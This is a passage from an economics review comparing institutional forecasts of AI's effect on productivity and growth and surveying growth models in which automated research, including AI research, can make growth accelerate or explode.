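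The note retains little of the warning about scientific discovery. Beneath the chart of European gains, it states that the analysis rests on "existing economic structures". The main text adds that estimates of longer-term gains are typically larger but very uncertain, partly because economists are still studying how AI will interact with Europe's institutions and energy supply. Both statements are accurate, but a minister could reasonably conclude from them that the long-term figure is uncertain because of slow adoption and expensive electricity, and not realize that the model behind the 1% also leaves out AI's effect on discovery.

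### Assumed rises in productivity

Other economists assume an overall rise in productivity growth instead of building it up from tasks. At the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, which would make productivity about 16% higher after a decade than without AI. They used this assumption in a model with many industries to estimate AI's effects on output, employment and inflation. According to Cerutti and colleagues' summary of the results, the effect on inflation depends on whether people expect the gains. If they do not, prices may rise more slowly at first, because output grows before spending does.

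An assumption like this is defensible in a study of inflation. A central bank needs to know how prices respond when productivity rises, and that response is much the same whether the rise comes from faster office work or better batteries. The 1.5 points are less useful as a forecast of growth, because they are an assumption that the model could not test.

The World Bank's scenarios are more recent and more ambitious. World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), a box by Kose and Stamm in the Bank's June 2026 report on the world economy, starts from a baseline in which world TFP grows by 0.8% a year through the 2020s and 2030s. Three scenarios then raise that rate from 2026 to 2039:

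| Scenario | TFP growth per year | TFP relative to baseline by the end of 2039 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of published estimates | 1.4% | about 9% higher |
| Optimistic estimates | 1.8% | about 15% higher |
| Transformative | 2.7% | about 30% higher |

The last column compounds the Bank's growth rates. In the transformative scenario, world growth in the 2030s would be faster than in any decade since the 1970s. Kose and Stamm describe the scenarios as illustrative upper bounds, not forecasts, partly because the scenarios apply the same gains to rich and poor countries. To keep the calculation simple, they also pass extra TFP growth directly into output, without any further response from investment or trade.

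The transformative figure of 2.7% repeats the fastest ten-year productivity growth on record across economies. It therefore includes whatever research contributed to growth in that decade, but people did that research, and an economy growing so fast may also have been catching up by adopting technology invented elsewhere. Machines had never taken over research, so the historical record cannot show what happens when they do. The record is also a poor upper bound, because the growth models in which research accelerates are the ones that predict unprecedented growth.

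France's commission on AI reasoned similarly in 2024, using the effects of electricity and information technology to suggest that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. Cerutti and colleagues check their own assumption against history, noting that the information technology sector contributed about 0.47 points a year to US TFP growth between 1995 and 2006, roughly as much as AI does in their high scenario. A good part of that contribution came from better chips and software, which were products of research. A comparison with past technologies therefore implicitly includes some research, at the pace of human researchers.

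A forecaster therefore cannot correct all these estimates in the same way. Misch and colleagues' formula leaves out faster discovery, so a forecaster could estimate its effect separately and add it to the 1.1%. Adding it to the World Bank's 2.7% or the BIS's 1.5 points might count the same gain twice, because nobody has said what those figures include. Those assumed rises also stay fixed however much output grows, so even if they are large enough to include automated research, they leave out the loop by which research would raise its own funding.

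### Automated research without a number

The fullest discussion of research in an IMF publication comes from a workshop the IMF held in December 2025 with a University of Virginia initiative on the economics of transformative AI. The workshop brought together AI specialists, academics and IMF economists. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. It lists three ways AI affects growth: automating tasks, making people more productive within tasks, and speeding up research and development.

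They then consider the automation of AI research itself, in which better AI systems help to build still better ones. They write that this could create powerful feedback, but that an "intelligence explosion" is not inevitable, because research runs into diminishing returns and researchers have to check whether new ideas work. In semi-endogenous growth models, the feedback may lead to "bounded or explosive outcomes", depending on its strength and the returns to scale. Neither Misch nor Cerutti discusses this.

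Still, none of this turns into an estimate. On the workshop's second day, around 50 participants discussed two scenarios for the next five years. In both, AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. The scenarios differ only in how quickly firms and institutions adopt it. In the "baseline" scenario, regulation, public resistance, skill shortages and a lack of infrastructure slow adoption, while in the "runaway" scenario it spreads quickly. Participants expected higher productivity and more investment to raise output in both scenarios, and to raise it more in the runaway one.

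An AI system that could do most cognitive work could presumably do much of the work of a laboratory too. Yet the exercise did not vary how much AI speeds up research or how hard new ideas are to find. It compared slow and fast adoption, a sensible choice because the participants mainly wanted to work out what AI would mean for taxes, banks, jobs and monetary policy. But that comparison does not show whether the feedback described on the first day would be noticeable within the five years.

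The only estimates of AI's effect on GDP that Barhoumi and colleagues chart in their summary are those of Cerutti and colleagues. This is in some tension with their call to treat AI as a "macro-critical transition rather than a standard technology shock", since AI enters GIMF as a technology shock. They note that the chart leaves out institutional and organisational obstacles, which would make its figures too high, but not that it also leaves out accelerated research, which would make them too low. Like the working papers, the summary does not represent the IMF's views.

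In the World Bank's box, Kose and Stamm observe that the most transformative projections also emphasise faster scientific discovery, citing a 2023 work by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, but the Bank's own scenarios do not treat it separately. Kose and Stamm end by listing AI-driven innovation in "scientific discovery and processes" among the subjects that need further research.

### The estimates side by side

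Of the documents in the table, only the *World Economic Outlook* is a regular official forecast. The others are staff papers, commissioned or private studies, illustrative scenarios or briefing material.

| Institution and document | Date | Where AI enters | Treatment of research | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMF, *World Economic Outlook* | October 2026 | Investment and trade in AI equipment | No chapter or box on AI and productivity | World growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, from all causes |
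| IMF staff, Misch and colleagues | April 2025 | Cost of existing tasks | Excluded by stated scope | European TFP up 1.1% in 5 years |
| IMF staff, Cerutti and colleagues | April 2025 | Assumed TFP gain, scaled by region | Absent, and not listed as a limitation | World GDP up 1.3% to nearly 4% in 10 years |
| IMF staff, Barhoumi and colleagues | April 2026 | Tasks, research and AI research | Discussed, including feedback | No estimate of its own |
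| Note for EU finance ministers | September 2026 | Relies on Misch and Cerutti | Longer-term gains called larger but uncertain | European TFP up around 1% in 5 years |
| World Bank, scenarios | June 2026 | Assumed TFP growth | Not separated; left to further research | TFP growth up 0.6 to 1.9 points a year |
| BIS staff, Aldasoro and colleagues | 2024 | Assumed productivity growth | Not separated | Productivity growth up 1.5 points a year (assumed) |
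| Bergeaud, for the European Central Bank's forum | 2024 | Cost of existing tasks | No term in the formula | Euro area productivity up 2.9% in total |
| OECD staff, Filippucci and colleagues | 2024 | Cost of existing tasks, with links between industries | No equation for new ideas | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, Briggs and Kodnani | 2023 | Savings on existing work | No part in the calculation | World GDP up 7% in 10 years |
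| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | Cost of existing tasks | No term in the formula | US GDP up 1.5% by 2035 |

The results are hard to compare because some refer to GDP and others to TFP, and the periods and regions differ. Cerutti and colleagues' assumptions for the world amount to 0.08 to 0.24 percentage points of annual TFP growth, and the World Bank's to 0.6 to 1.9. The size of an estimate also does not reliably show whether it includes research. Goldman Sachs's estimate for the United States, which counts only existing work, is equivalent to about 1 point a year. This is more than the World Bank assumes in its lowest scenario, which may already include research.

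## Estimates that add faster innovation without a feedback loop

Some economists do expect AI to make research more productive and growth to rise by a limited amount. Several of them call AI an "invention in the method of invention". The phrase goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the method of invention. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn, because hybridisation gave breeders a way to develop a superior variety for each region.

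In the idea production function, such an invention raises θ, the general efficiency of research. A single rise in θ has a level effect if β is above zero and a growth effect if β is zero. The growth rate does not keep rising in either case, because research has improved only once. It would keep rising only if the results of research kept improving research strongly enough. Any estimate of steady growth therefore needs an assumption that rules out such strong feedback, which economists may argue for or simply impose.

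### An extra point of growth

In *Machines of mind*, a Brookings Institution essay, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two. Cognitive work accounts for about 60% of the economy, so by Hulten's theorem total productivity rises by 18% (30% × 60%). They spread this gain, the "Level" part of their "Level+Growth" scenario, over ten years.

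The "Growth" part arises because cognitive workers also make discoveries and put them to use. By the essay's reasoning, if these workers become 20% more productive, productivity growth also rises by 20%, for example from 2% a year to 2.4%. The scenario, however, adds a full percentage point to the 1.5% growth that the Congressional Budget Office projected, without deriving that figure. By the same reasoning, a 30% improvement would add 0.45 points, and a full point would require innovation to become 67% more productive.

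Compounding these rates gives the total rise in productivity:

| Scenario | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (1.5% a year) | 16% | 35% |
| Level (18% more over ten years) | 37% | 59% |
| Level, plus 0.45 points a year | 43% | 74% |
| Level+Growth (plus 1 point a year) | 51% | 93% |

In the first decade, most of the extra growth comes from cheaper production. The assumed percentage point from faster innovation matters more in the second decade, when it alone keeps growth above the baseline.

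The essay has probably influenced at least one institutional estimate. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), the BIS economists based their assumed 1.5 points a year on this essay and Goldman Sachs's forecast. Only one of those sources counts faster innovation, so it is even harder to tell what the 1.5 points include.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that the boost to growth lasts "in perpetuity", which amounts to assuming that β is zero. If β is instead 3, Jones's value for the US economy, λ is 1, and all productivity growth comes from technology, the same improvement in research would raise productivity by 12% after 20 years and never by more than 19%. If the extra percentage point of growth lasted, productivity would be 22% higher after 20 years.

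Part of their growth channel may also actually be a level effect. They suggest that managers who roll out innovations matter even more than scientists. But if AI helps firms adopt each discovery five years sooner, the economy gets five years of progress early, worth about 8% at baseline growth, and then grows at the same rate as before.

The essay says in one sentence that growth would speed up further if AI improved AI itself, but its scenario leaves this out without explanation. The essay clearly does not treat such acceleration as impossible, since it later mentions a possible "growth take-off" if machines can replace people in most tasks. The scenario assumes the steady extra point for illustration.

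The same is true of a much smaller estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr, projects US GDP per person to 2050 in four scenarios. The first continues the average growth since 1870 of about 1.9% a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which leaves GDP per person about 3% higher in 2050 than in the first. In the other two, machines surpass human intelligence and either end scarcity or cause human extinction.

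The chart contains no model of AI. Wynne and Derr label the two extreme lines hypothetical, and took the 0.3 points from the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3 points. The median of that range, 1.5 points, would leave income in 2050 about 16% higher. They reasonably give the extremes little weight because there is little empirical evidence for them, but that does not explain why the chart has nothing between a 3% gain and the end of scarcity. They describe such a case in their text, writing that AI could lower the cost of discovery and help to reverse the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues documented. They also mention the AI model that predicts protein structures, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. But none of the four lines represents faster discovery by itself, and the boost in the moderate one stops after ten years.

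Cerutti and colleagues credit Aghion and Bunel with identifying idea generation as a channel for AI, but Aghion and Bunel's estimates do not isolate it. The task formula gives 0.68 points a year. Cunningham reports that they also compared AI with earlier technologies. By that method, AI adds 0.8 points a year if it resembles the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in 1920s Europe. Investment could explain the gap between the two methods, so the gap should not be read as the contribution of new ideas. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get labour productivity, which turns 0.68 into 1.0. The historical method also assumes that AI will do no better than electricity did, so it cannot be evidence against acceleration.

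### A comparison without an estimate

Baily returned to the subject in 2025 with different co-authors, two of them at the Federal Reserve Board. Their staff paper, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, is the source of the comparison with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. They conclude that AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they do not model growth or estimate how many percentage points AI will add to it. The paper presents their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

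Baily and colleagues' evidence for the microscope is mostly about how much researchers use AI. Scientists make up 0.9% of US workers but account for 6.4% of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Tasks closely related to discovery, such as modelling physical systems, make up only 0.9% of all requests. About 60 public companies a quarter mention AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. From these figures, AI seems to have become a common research tool, but scientists who use it every day may not make discoveries any faster. Early drafts cited a study that seemed to measure such a speed-up in materials science. Baily and colleagues dropped it as evidence after the author's institution questioned the work, and wrote that credible evidence on the subject would be timely.

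The paper is also unclear about whether AI's effect would last. It describes inventions like the microscope as raising productivity growth for a sustained period, yet it forecasts a contribution to the *level* of productivity. If ideas are getting harder to find, a level effect is the better description. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a journal article by the same team (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), predicts higher growth but again gives no number. It warns that earlier digital technology may already account for much of recent growth, in which case generative AI would have to match that contribution just to keep growth where it is.

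Both papers describe the parts of a feedback loop separately. Research keeps improving AI, and AI helps with research. The cost of training a model of a given size, for example, halved about every eight months until 2024. Neither paper estimates how fast growth would be if AI did more and more of the research that improves AI. Because a microscope does not design better microscopes, comparing AI to one makes this omission easy to miss.

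In a box on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can), the 2025 paper explains why it ignores complete automation. It argues that a forecast has to say when a technology will be practical and affordable, and that such predictions have a poor record. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to perform every human function in organisations well before 1985. The argument is a good one against building a forecast around a date for general intelligence, but it is a weaker one for leaving out a feedback loop, which could start to matter while people still do part of the research.

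### An innovation sector with a fixed lead

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) quantify the idea in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They use "innovation" instead of "invention" to signal that AI can improve marketing, design and logistics as well as scientific research.

They divide the economy into two parts. The upstream sector produces knowledge that firms can own and use for years, such as software, designs, brands and the results of R&D. The downstream sector uses this knowledge, along with workers and machines, to produce everything else. A bank's own programmers count as upstream, even though the bank is downstream. With the simplifications that they use for their forecast, AI's contribution is

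extra growth = upstream lead × upstream share × (1 + 1 ÷ labour's share)

Growth here means annual growth in output per hour worked. The upstream lead is how many percentage points faster AI makes TFP grow in the upstream sector than elsewhere. The upstream share is the upstream sector's share of the economy, and labour's share is the share of income that goes to workers. Multiplying the lead by the upstream share gives the "production effect", the direct gain from making software and other knowledge more efficiently. The rest of the gain is the "use effect", which comes from other firms using more of this knowledge as it gets cheaper.

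| | United States | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream lead | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| Upstream share | 15% | 10% |
| Labour's share | 60% | 60% |
| Production effect | 0.38 points | 0.10 points |
| Use effect | 0.63 points | 0.17 points |
| Extra growth per year | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

The estimate for the United States is large mainly because the innovation sector is already large. Steam engines improved quickly too, but they made up so little of the British economy before 1800 that they added only 0.01 percentage points a year to growth. They took about a century to reach 4% of GDP, roughly the share that software production already has in some countries.

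The upstream lead is the least certain input. From 2012 to 2017, TFP in US software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole. From 2017 to 2024 the gap was 4.7 points, and Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase of 2.6 points to AI. They date the change from 2017 because researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and they acknowledge that further research is needed to establish that AI caused the acceleration.

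Bontadini and colleagues also apply this figure to activities more than twice as large as the software industries it describes. Those industries make up about 6% of the business economy. If only they gained, the formula would give roughly 0.4 points a year instead of 1. Bontadini and colleagues support the wider application with price evidence. Between 2019 and 2022, prices for upstream products as a whole fell by 2.5% a year relative to other output. But that fall reflects the sector's entire lead, including any lead it had before AI.

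For Europe they choose a lead of 1 point because its software industries have a weaker record. This, too, is a judgement.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in a short article with almost the same title, report historical results for the United States. Software products and software R&D contributed half of the 2% annual growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of its acceleration since 2012–2017. These figures count all software, with or without AI. They are consistent with Carollo and colleagues' finding that the causes of the recent pickup predate the spread of generative AI.

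The model does include some feedback. Software developers use software, and higher output pays for more capital of every kind, which raises output again. But if labour earns 60% of income and capital 40%, each round of investment adds only 40% as much as the one before. The sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on comes to 1.67, which is the 1 ÷ 0.6 in the formula. Changing labour's share to 55% or 65% barely affects the result for the United States, which stays between 0.95 and 1.06 points.

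The fixed upstream lead is the main thing preventing acceleration. It is set outside the model, so it would stay at 2.5 points even if the innovation sector doubled its output or invented far better AI. It also would not shrink as ideas got harder to find. Bontadini and colleagues argue that returns to AI are unlikely to diminish soon, and they call their estimates a lower bound because they leave out the benefits of one firm's knowledge to others. They qualify this because large firms now guard their software and data closely. Like Acemoglu, they also leave out the possibility that AI will change the process of science. They acknowledge that the estimate could be too low, but they give no argument for the constant lead that their formula requires.

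### Research that depends more on computers

Besiroglu and colleagues come closest to closing the loop. In their model, research uses capital as well as people. With the letters that Jones uses for technology and for the difficulty of finding ideas, their idea production function is

growth of A = B · K^κ · L^σ · A^(−β)

K is research capital (such as computers), L is the number of researchers, and B is a constant. The exponents κ and σ measure how much each input adds. In this model, economic growth pays for more research computers but does not produce more people. The additional computers add to growth again, and this loop is stronger the more research depends on capital.

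To measure that dependence, Besiroglu and colleagues studied two computer vision problems, classifying images and finding objects in them. They collected experiments published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated how much computing each had used and how skilled its research team was. To estimate skill, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from information about its authors. They then compared papers from the same period, whose teams could draw on roughly the same existing knowledge. For both problems combined, doubling the computing was associated with 11–13% faster progress.

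This implies that a laboratory doing such research should spend 34–37% of its budget on computing, whereas equipment takes 3–20% in most US science and engineering. If all research came to depend on capital as much as computer vision does, US productivity would eventually grow by 2.1–2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021.

The steady growth rate of technology in this model is (κ + σ) ÷ (β − κ) times the growth rate of the population. Besiroglu and colleagues set σ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, based on earlier research, and a population growth of 1% reproduces their results. The first and last two rows of this table extend the same formula to other cases:

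| Capital's share of research spending | κ | Steady growth of productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.0% |
| 34% (computer vision, lower estimate) | 0.21 | 2.1% |
| 37% (computer vision, higher estimate) | 0.24 | 2.4% |
| 44% (object detection, higher estimate) | 0.32 | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 56% or more | 0.50 or more | None: growth keeps accelerating |

Growth settles down only if κ is smaller than β. When technology improves by 1%, the economy can eventually afford about 1% more research capital, which speeds up research by κ%, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it by β%. Besiroglu and colleagues impose the condition at the outset, explaining that it keeps growth from exploding, and their estimates satisfy it. But their estimate of the capital share κ is 44%, which is not very far from the 56% for β. Growth becomes extremely sensitive to κ as it approaches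 β.

They also assume that the shift towards capital happens only once. Their evidence makes this doubtful, since the computing power used for leading AI models was doubling about every six months. They point out that if research kept becoming more capital-intensive, it would end up fully automated and growth could become unbounded. They leave that possibility to later work because they had no data on whether the capital intensity of AI research changes over time.

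Extending the results from computer vision to all research may be too optimistic. Computer vision researchers have plenty of labelled data and can test an idea by running a program, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Besiroglu and colleagues checked how easily computing can replace scientists and found that their data fit the model's assumption, but they checked this only for the same two problems. The higher growth rates are also long-run rates, and the model does not show how many years the economy would take to reach them.

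The value of β matters even more. Jones's estimate of 3 for the US economy assumes that λ is 1. Extra inputs add less to research in this model, so the comparable value is nearer 1.5, still three times what Besiroglu and colleagues assume. Raising capital's share of research spending from 10% to 34% would then increase growth by about half instead of doubling it. Acceleration would also be much harder to reach, because κ would have to exceed 1.5. Doubling the computers without adding researchers would then have to make research almost three times as fast.

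## Growth models in which automated research feeds on itself

Besiroglu and colleagues left open what would happen if machines gradually took over research until it needed no people. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already studied that case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter. They show that the idea feedback loop can then make growth accelerate without limit, and they work out how strong the loop has to be for this to happen. Their result is the main theoretical reason to worry about forecasts that omit automated research.

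They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises for ever but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date. Infinite output is impossible, so a Type II result means that the growth rate would keep rising until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy, stopped it.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), gives two reasons why many models of AI concern production rather than research: economists understand production better, and machines have historically replaced low-skilled work. Trammell and Korinek doubt that the second reason still holds. When Eloundou and colleagues assessed the exposure of 11 groups of occupations to language models, scientists and researchers were rated the most exposed.

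### The condition for accelerating growth

Take the production function Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), keep the number of workers fixed, and suppose that people always invest the same share of output. In the long run capital then grows as fast as output, so

growth of K = growth of A + α × growth of K

growth of K = growth of A ÷ (1 − α)

If α is 0.35, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1.54%. The extra 0.54% comes from repeated rounds of investment, as in Bontadini and colleagues' formula.

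Now let machines do a share s of research tasks and people the rest. In the version that Aghion and colleagues use here, 1% more capital raises research effort by s%. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A = constant × A^(−β) × K^(λs)

As in Besiroglu and colleagues' model, a 1% improvement in technology slows further progress by about β%, but here the economy can afford 1 ÷ (1 − α) per cent more capital, which speeds it up by λs ÷ (1 − α) per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if

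λ · s ÷ (1 − α) > β

If the two sides are equal, growth is constant. If the left side is smaller, growth fades unless the population grows.

Aghion and colleagues write the condition with different symbols, as σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ) > 1. Their σ measures how strongly technology raises output, and is 1 in the production function above. Their β is the exponent on capital in research, which is λs here, and their 1−φ is this section's β. With those substitutions, the two conditions are identical.

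Philip Trammell pointed out that the last step of their published proof was wrong, then supplied a correct one. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) later posted a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in December 2025. The condition still holds in both proofs.

The note also compares this feedback to the "loop gain" of a circuit. Better technology raises capital by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − α), and more capital raises the level of technology by a factor of λs ÷ β. The product of these factors is how much of an improvement comes back after one trip around the loop. If the product is less than 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the total is finite, but if it is greater than 1, the rounds keep getting bigger.

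### If machines take over only research

Jones's estimates for the US economy are λ = 1 and β = 3. With α at 0.35 and machines doing all research, the left side of the condition is 1.54, about half of what acceleration requires. The loop gain is 1.54 × 1/3, or 0.51. A discovery that improves technology by 1% leads to another 0.51%, then 0.26%, and so on, for a total of about 2%. Automating research would roughly double the eventual technological gain from each discovery, but would not cause runaway growth.

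That would require α to exceed two thirds. Aghion and colleagues interpret α as the share of production tasks that machines do, so production would have to be largely automated as well. If machines did only half of research, α would have to exceed 83%.

Growth may still take off slowly after the economy crosses the threshold. The same equation gives the time until output becomes infinite, which is 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and the gap between the two sides of the condition. The table assumes that machines do all research, the population is constant and technology initially grows at 1% a year.

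| Capital's share in production (α) | Extra research effort from 1% better technology | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 1.5% | Slows down |
| 60% | 2.5% | Slows down |
| 67% | 3% | Stays constant |
| 70% | 3.3% | Accelerates, explosion after 300 years |
| 80% | 5% | Accelerates, explosion after 50 years |
| 90% | 10% | Accelerates, explosion after 14 years |

In the 80% case, the growth rate of technology takes 25 years to rise from 1% to 2%. The dates are rough. They would be later if investment could not keep up with output, and earlier if automation sharply raised research effort at the start, because growth would then begin at a higher rate.

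Aghion and colleagues have a better-known example in which automating research alone produces a Type II explosion, while people still do all the production. The example assumes that φ is positive, which in the notation used here means that β is below 1, so it fails when β is 3. They acknowledge this in their discussion of objections, noting that the evidence on ideas getting harder to find is consistent with low values of φ.

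Trammell and Korinek set a still stricter condition, that λ itself must exceed β, because they assume that capital cannot make up for scarce workers in production and so grows only in proportion to technology. λ is usually estimated at about a third of β. At that ratio, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, for example, technology's growth rate rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

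They still expect a period of rapid growth on the way there. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. On Jones's figures, a single doubling of research effort eventually raises technology by only 26%, but several quick doublings would raise its level much further. Spending on computers and similar equipment is still under 2% of US GDP, so the number of chips could grow a lot before a shortage of workers to build them limits growth.

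Trammell and Korinek also argue that the boost might not be temporary in practice, because automated researchers could invent machines that do the remaining production work. Faster research would then bring forward the conditions for lasting acceleration, even though it could not meet them alone. This argument seems stronger than any that treats α as fixed, but it depends on automated research being able to solve problems in robotics and other physical technology quickly.

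### If machines also take over production

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), put the two kinds of automation in one model. They sort tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and let the range of tasks machines can do expand over time.

Their most quoted figures come from the version without automated research, in which the technology level A never changes:

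| Scenario | Pace of automation | Growth of output | Automated research? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year | No |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | 18% a year after the transition | No |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Also 18%, but sooner | No |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, the rest slowly | A burst, then slower growth | No |
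| Extension with research | Research and production together | Keeps rising, infinite shortly after year 10 | Yes |

The 18% follows from a few assumptions. Once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and tear and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume leaves 0.36. Households also prefer to smooth their consumption over time, and the value Korinek and Suh choose for that preference makes growth half of 0.36. The calculation involves no discoveries. Machines build more machines of the same kind, which is the accumulation loop, and growth is very fast but constant.

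Adding research changes the result. Korinek and Suh find that if machines do a share Γ of research and a share Φ of production, growth becomes explosive once Γ ÷ (1 − Φ) exceeds β. This is the condition of Aghion and colleagues with λ equal to 1. As production approaches full automation, 1 − Φ approaches zero, so the ratio eventually exceeds β, however hard ideas are to find. If β is 3 and machines do 95% of production, growth becomes explosive once they do more than 15% of research.

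To prove this, Korinek and Suh assume that people save a constant share of output and that machines never wear out. In the version they simulate, households choose how much to save, and output still explodes. Wages eventually rise too, whereas they collapse in the AGI scenarios without research. Korinek and Suh warn that minerals, energy or other things in fixed supply would probably eventually limit both production and research, but they leave such limits out of this version. Trammell and Korinek think these limits are some way off, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income.

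A model that leaves out research can still predict growth of 18% a year, far above any institutional forecast, but it cannot predict a growth rate that keeps rising, because that requires technology to improve. The research need not be automated. In a fully automated economy, even human researchers working at their present pace would make growth accelerate, since each year's machines would be better at building the next year's. Automating research matters most before production is fully automated.

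### How well the estimates fit machines

The value of 3 for β comes from a century of human research, and machines might face different obstacles. Research productivity may have fallen partly because science recruited less able researchers as it grew. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek review, estimate that without this effect λ would be about three fifths of β. AI could avoid the effect by running copies of the best model. If λ is 1, β would then be about 1.7, and fully automating research would not quite be enough to make growth accelerate at today's α of 0.35. Growth would accelerate once α passed 0.4.

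Researchers need longer and longer to learn what earlier researchers found, which may be one reason research productivity is falling. An AI system that can absorb far more of the literature might not have this problem. But productivity may also be falling because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing: AI may be a better fisherman, "but it would not change what is in the pond".

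The evidence also constrains the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either number. Bloom and colleagues' data fit equally well if both are large or both are small. The threshold depends only on the ratio, but the speed of the explosion depends on the size of both numbers. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, and machines do all research and 80% of production, the condition still holds, but the explosion in the table is 500 years away instead of 50. Small values would make sense if experiments had to be done in sequence, because a million extra researchers would then mostly wait for the same results.

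Incentives are another obstacle. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until somebody makes a better one. If better ones arrive almost at once, it can expect little profit. Aghion and colleagues build a model in which machines do the first stage of each invention and people do the second. In the extreme case, innovation stops because nobody wants to pay for the second stage. Governments could pay for it instead, so this seems a weaker limit than the difficulty of the research.

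### Why AI software may be different

Much of the recent debate is about research into better AI rather than research in general. A better battery increases research effort only indirectly, by making the economy richer so that it can afford more researchers. But if better software lets the same chips run twice as many virtual researchers, research effort doubles straight away. Nobody has to build anything, and α drops out of the condition. Software progress then accelerates if λ exceeds β, with both measured for software alone.

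Economists can estimate the ratio by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the number of its researchers grew:

| Field | λ ÷ β |
| --- | --- |
| Whole economy (Bloom and colleagues) | About 1/3 |
| Whole economy, without the decline in researchers' ability (Ekerdt and Wu) | About 3/5 |
| AI software (Eth and Davidson) | Above 1 |
| Computer chips (from Bloom and colleagues) | About 5 |

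Trammell and Korinek report Eth and Davidson's estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than this efficiency, so the ratio of efficiency growth to researcher growth is above 1. The ratio of 5 for chips corresponds to Jones's β of 0.2.

Both estimates assume that the field's own researchers caused all the progress. Chip designers have also benefited from advances in optics and chemistry, and counting the researchers behind those advances would lower the ratio. Software researchers need computing power as well as people. Suppose that progress depended equally on the two, that the number of researchers doubled every 15 months and that computing for experiments doubled every six. Total research effort would then have doubled 1.4 times a year while software efficiency doubled once, giving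 a ratio of about 0.7. At that ratio, software progress would not accelerate on its own, even if better software also reduced the computing that experiments need. These figures are invented, but they show that an estimate only slightly above 1 could fall below 1 once computing is counted.

Training data could also run short. Much of the recent progress in AI came from learning to use internet text, and Trammell and Korinek suggest that further progress may require records of what people learn at work. These records accumulate with the economy rather than with the number of virtual researchers, so growth in the rest of the economy would eventually limit the pace of software progress.

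Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own. The estimates are about 50% for AI improving its own software, about 65% for AI improving chip technology, and about 80% for AI increasing chip production. They are judgements supported by qualitative arguments, and they concern progress in AI rather than growth in economic output.

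*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is more sceptical of a Type II explosion. It argues that AI progress can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new system always took at least three months, for example, at most four rounds would fit into a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, so this argument counts against a literal singularity in the models more than against acceleration.

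### Connecting AI research to the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these loops in a model of the whole economy. The model is semi-endogenous, so ideas get harder to find in every sector. The sectors form a network in which progress in one can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, whose work in turn helps chip designers.

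Two loops run through the network. In the technological loop, research in one sector speeds up research in others, which in turn speeds up research in the first. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate rises, if the combined strength of the two loops outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A loop too weak to produce explosive growth by itself can therefore still contribute to it.

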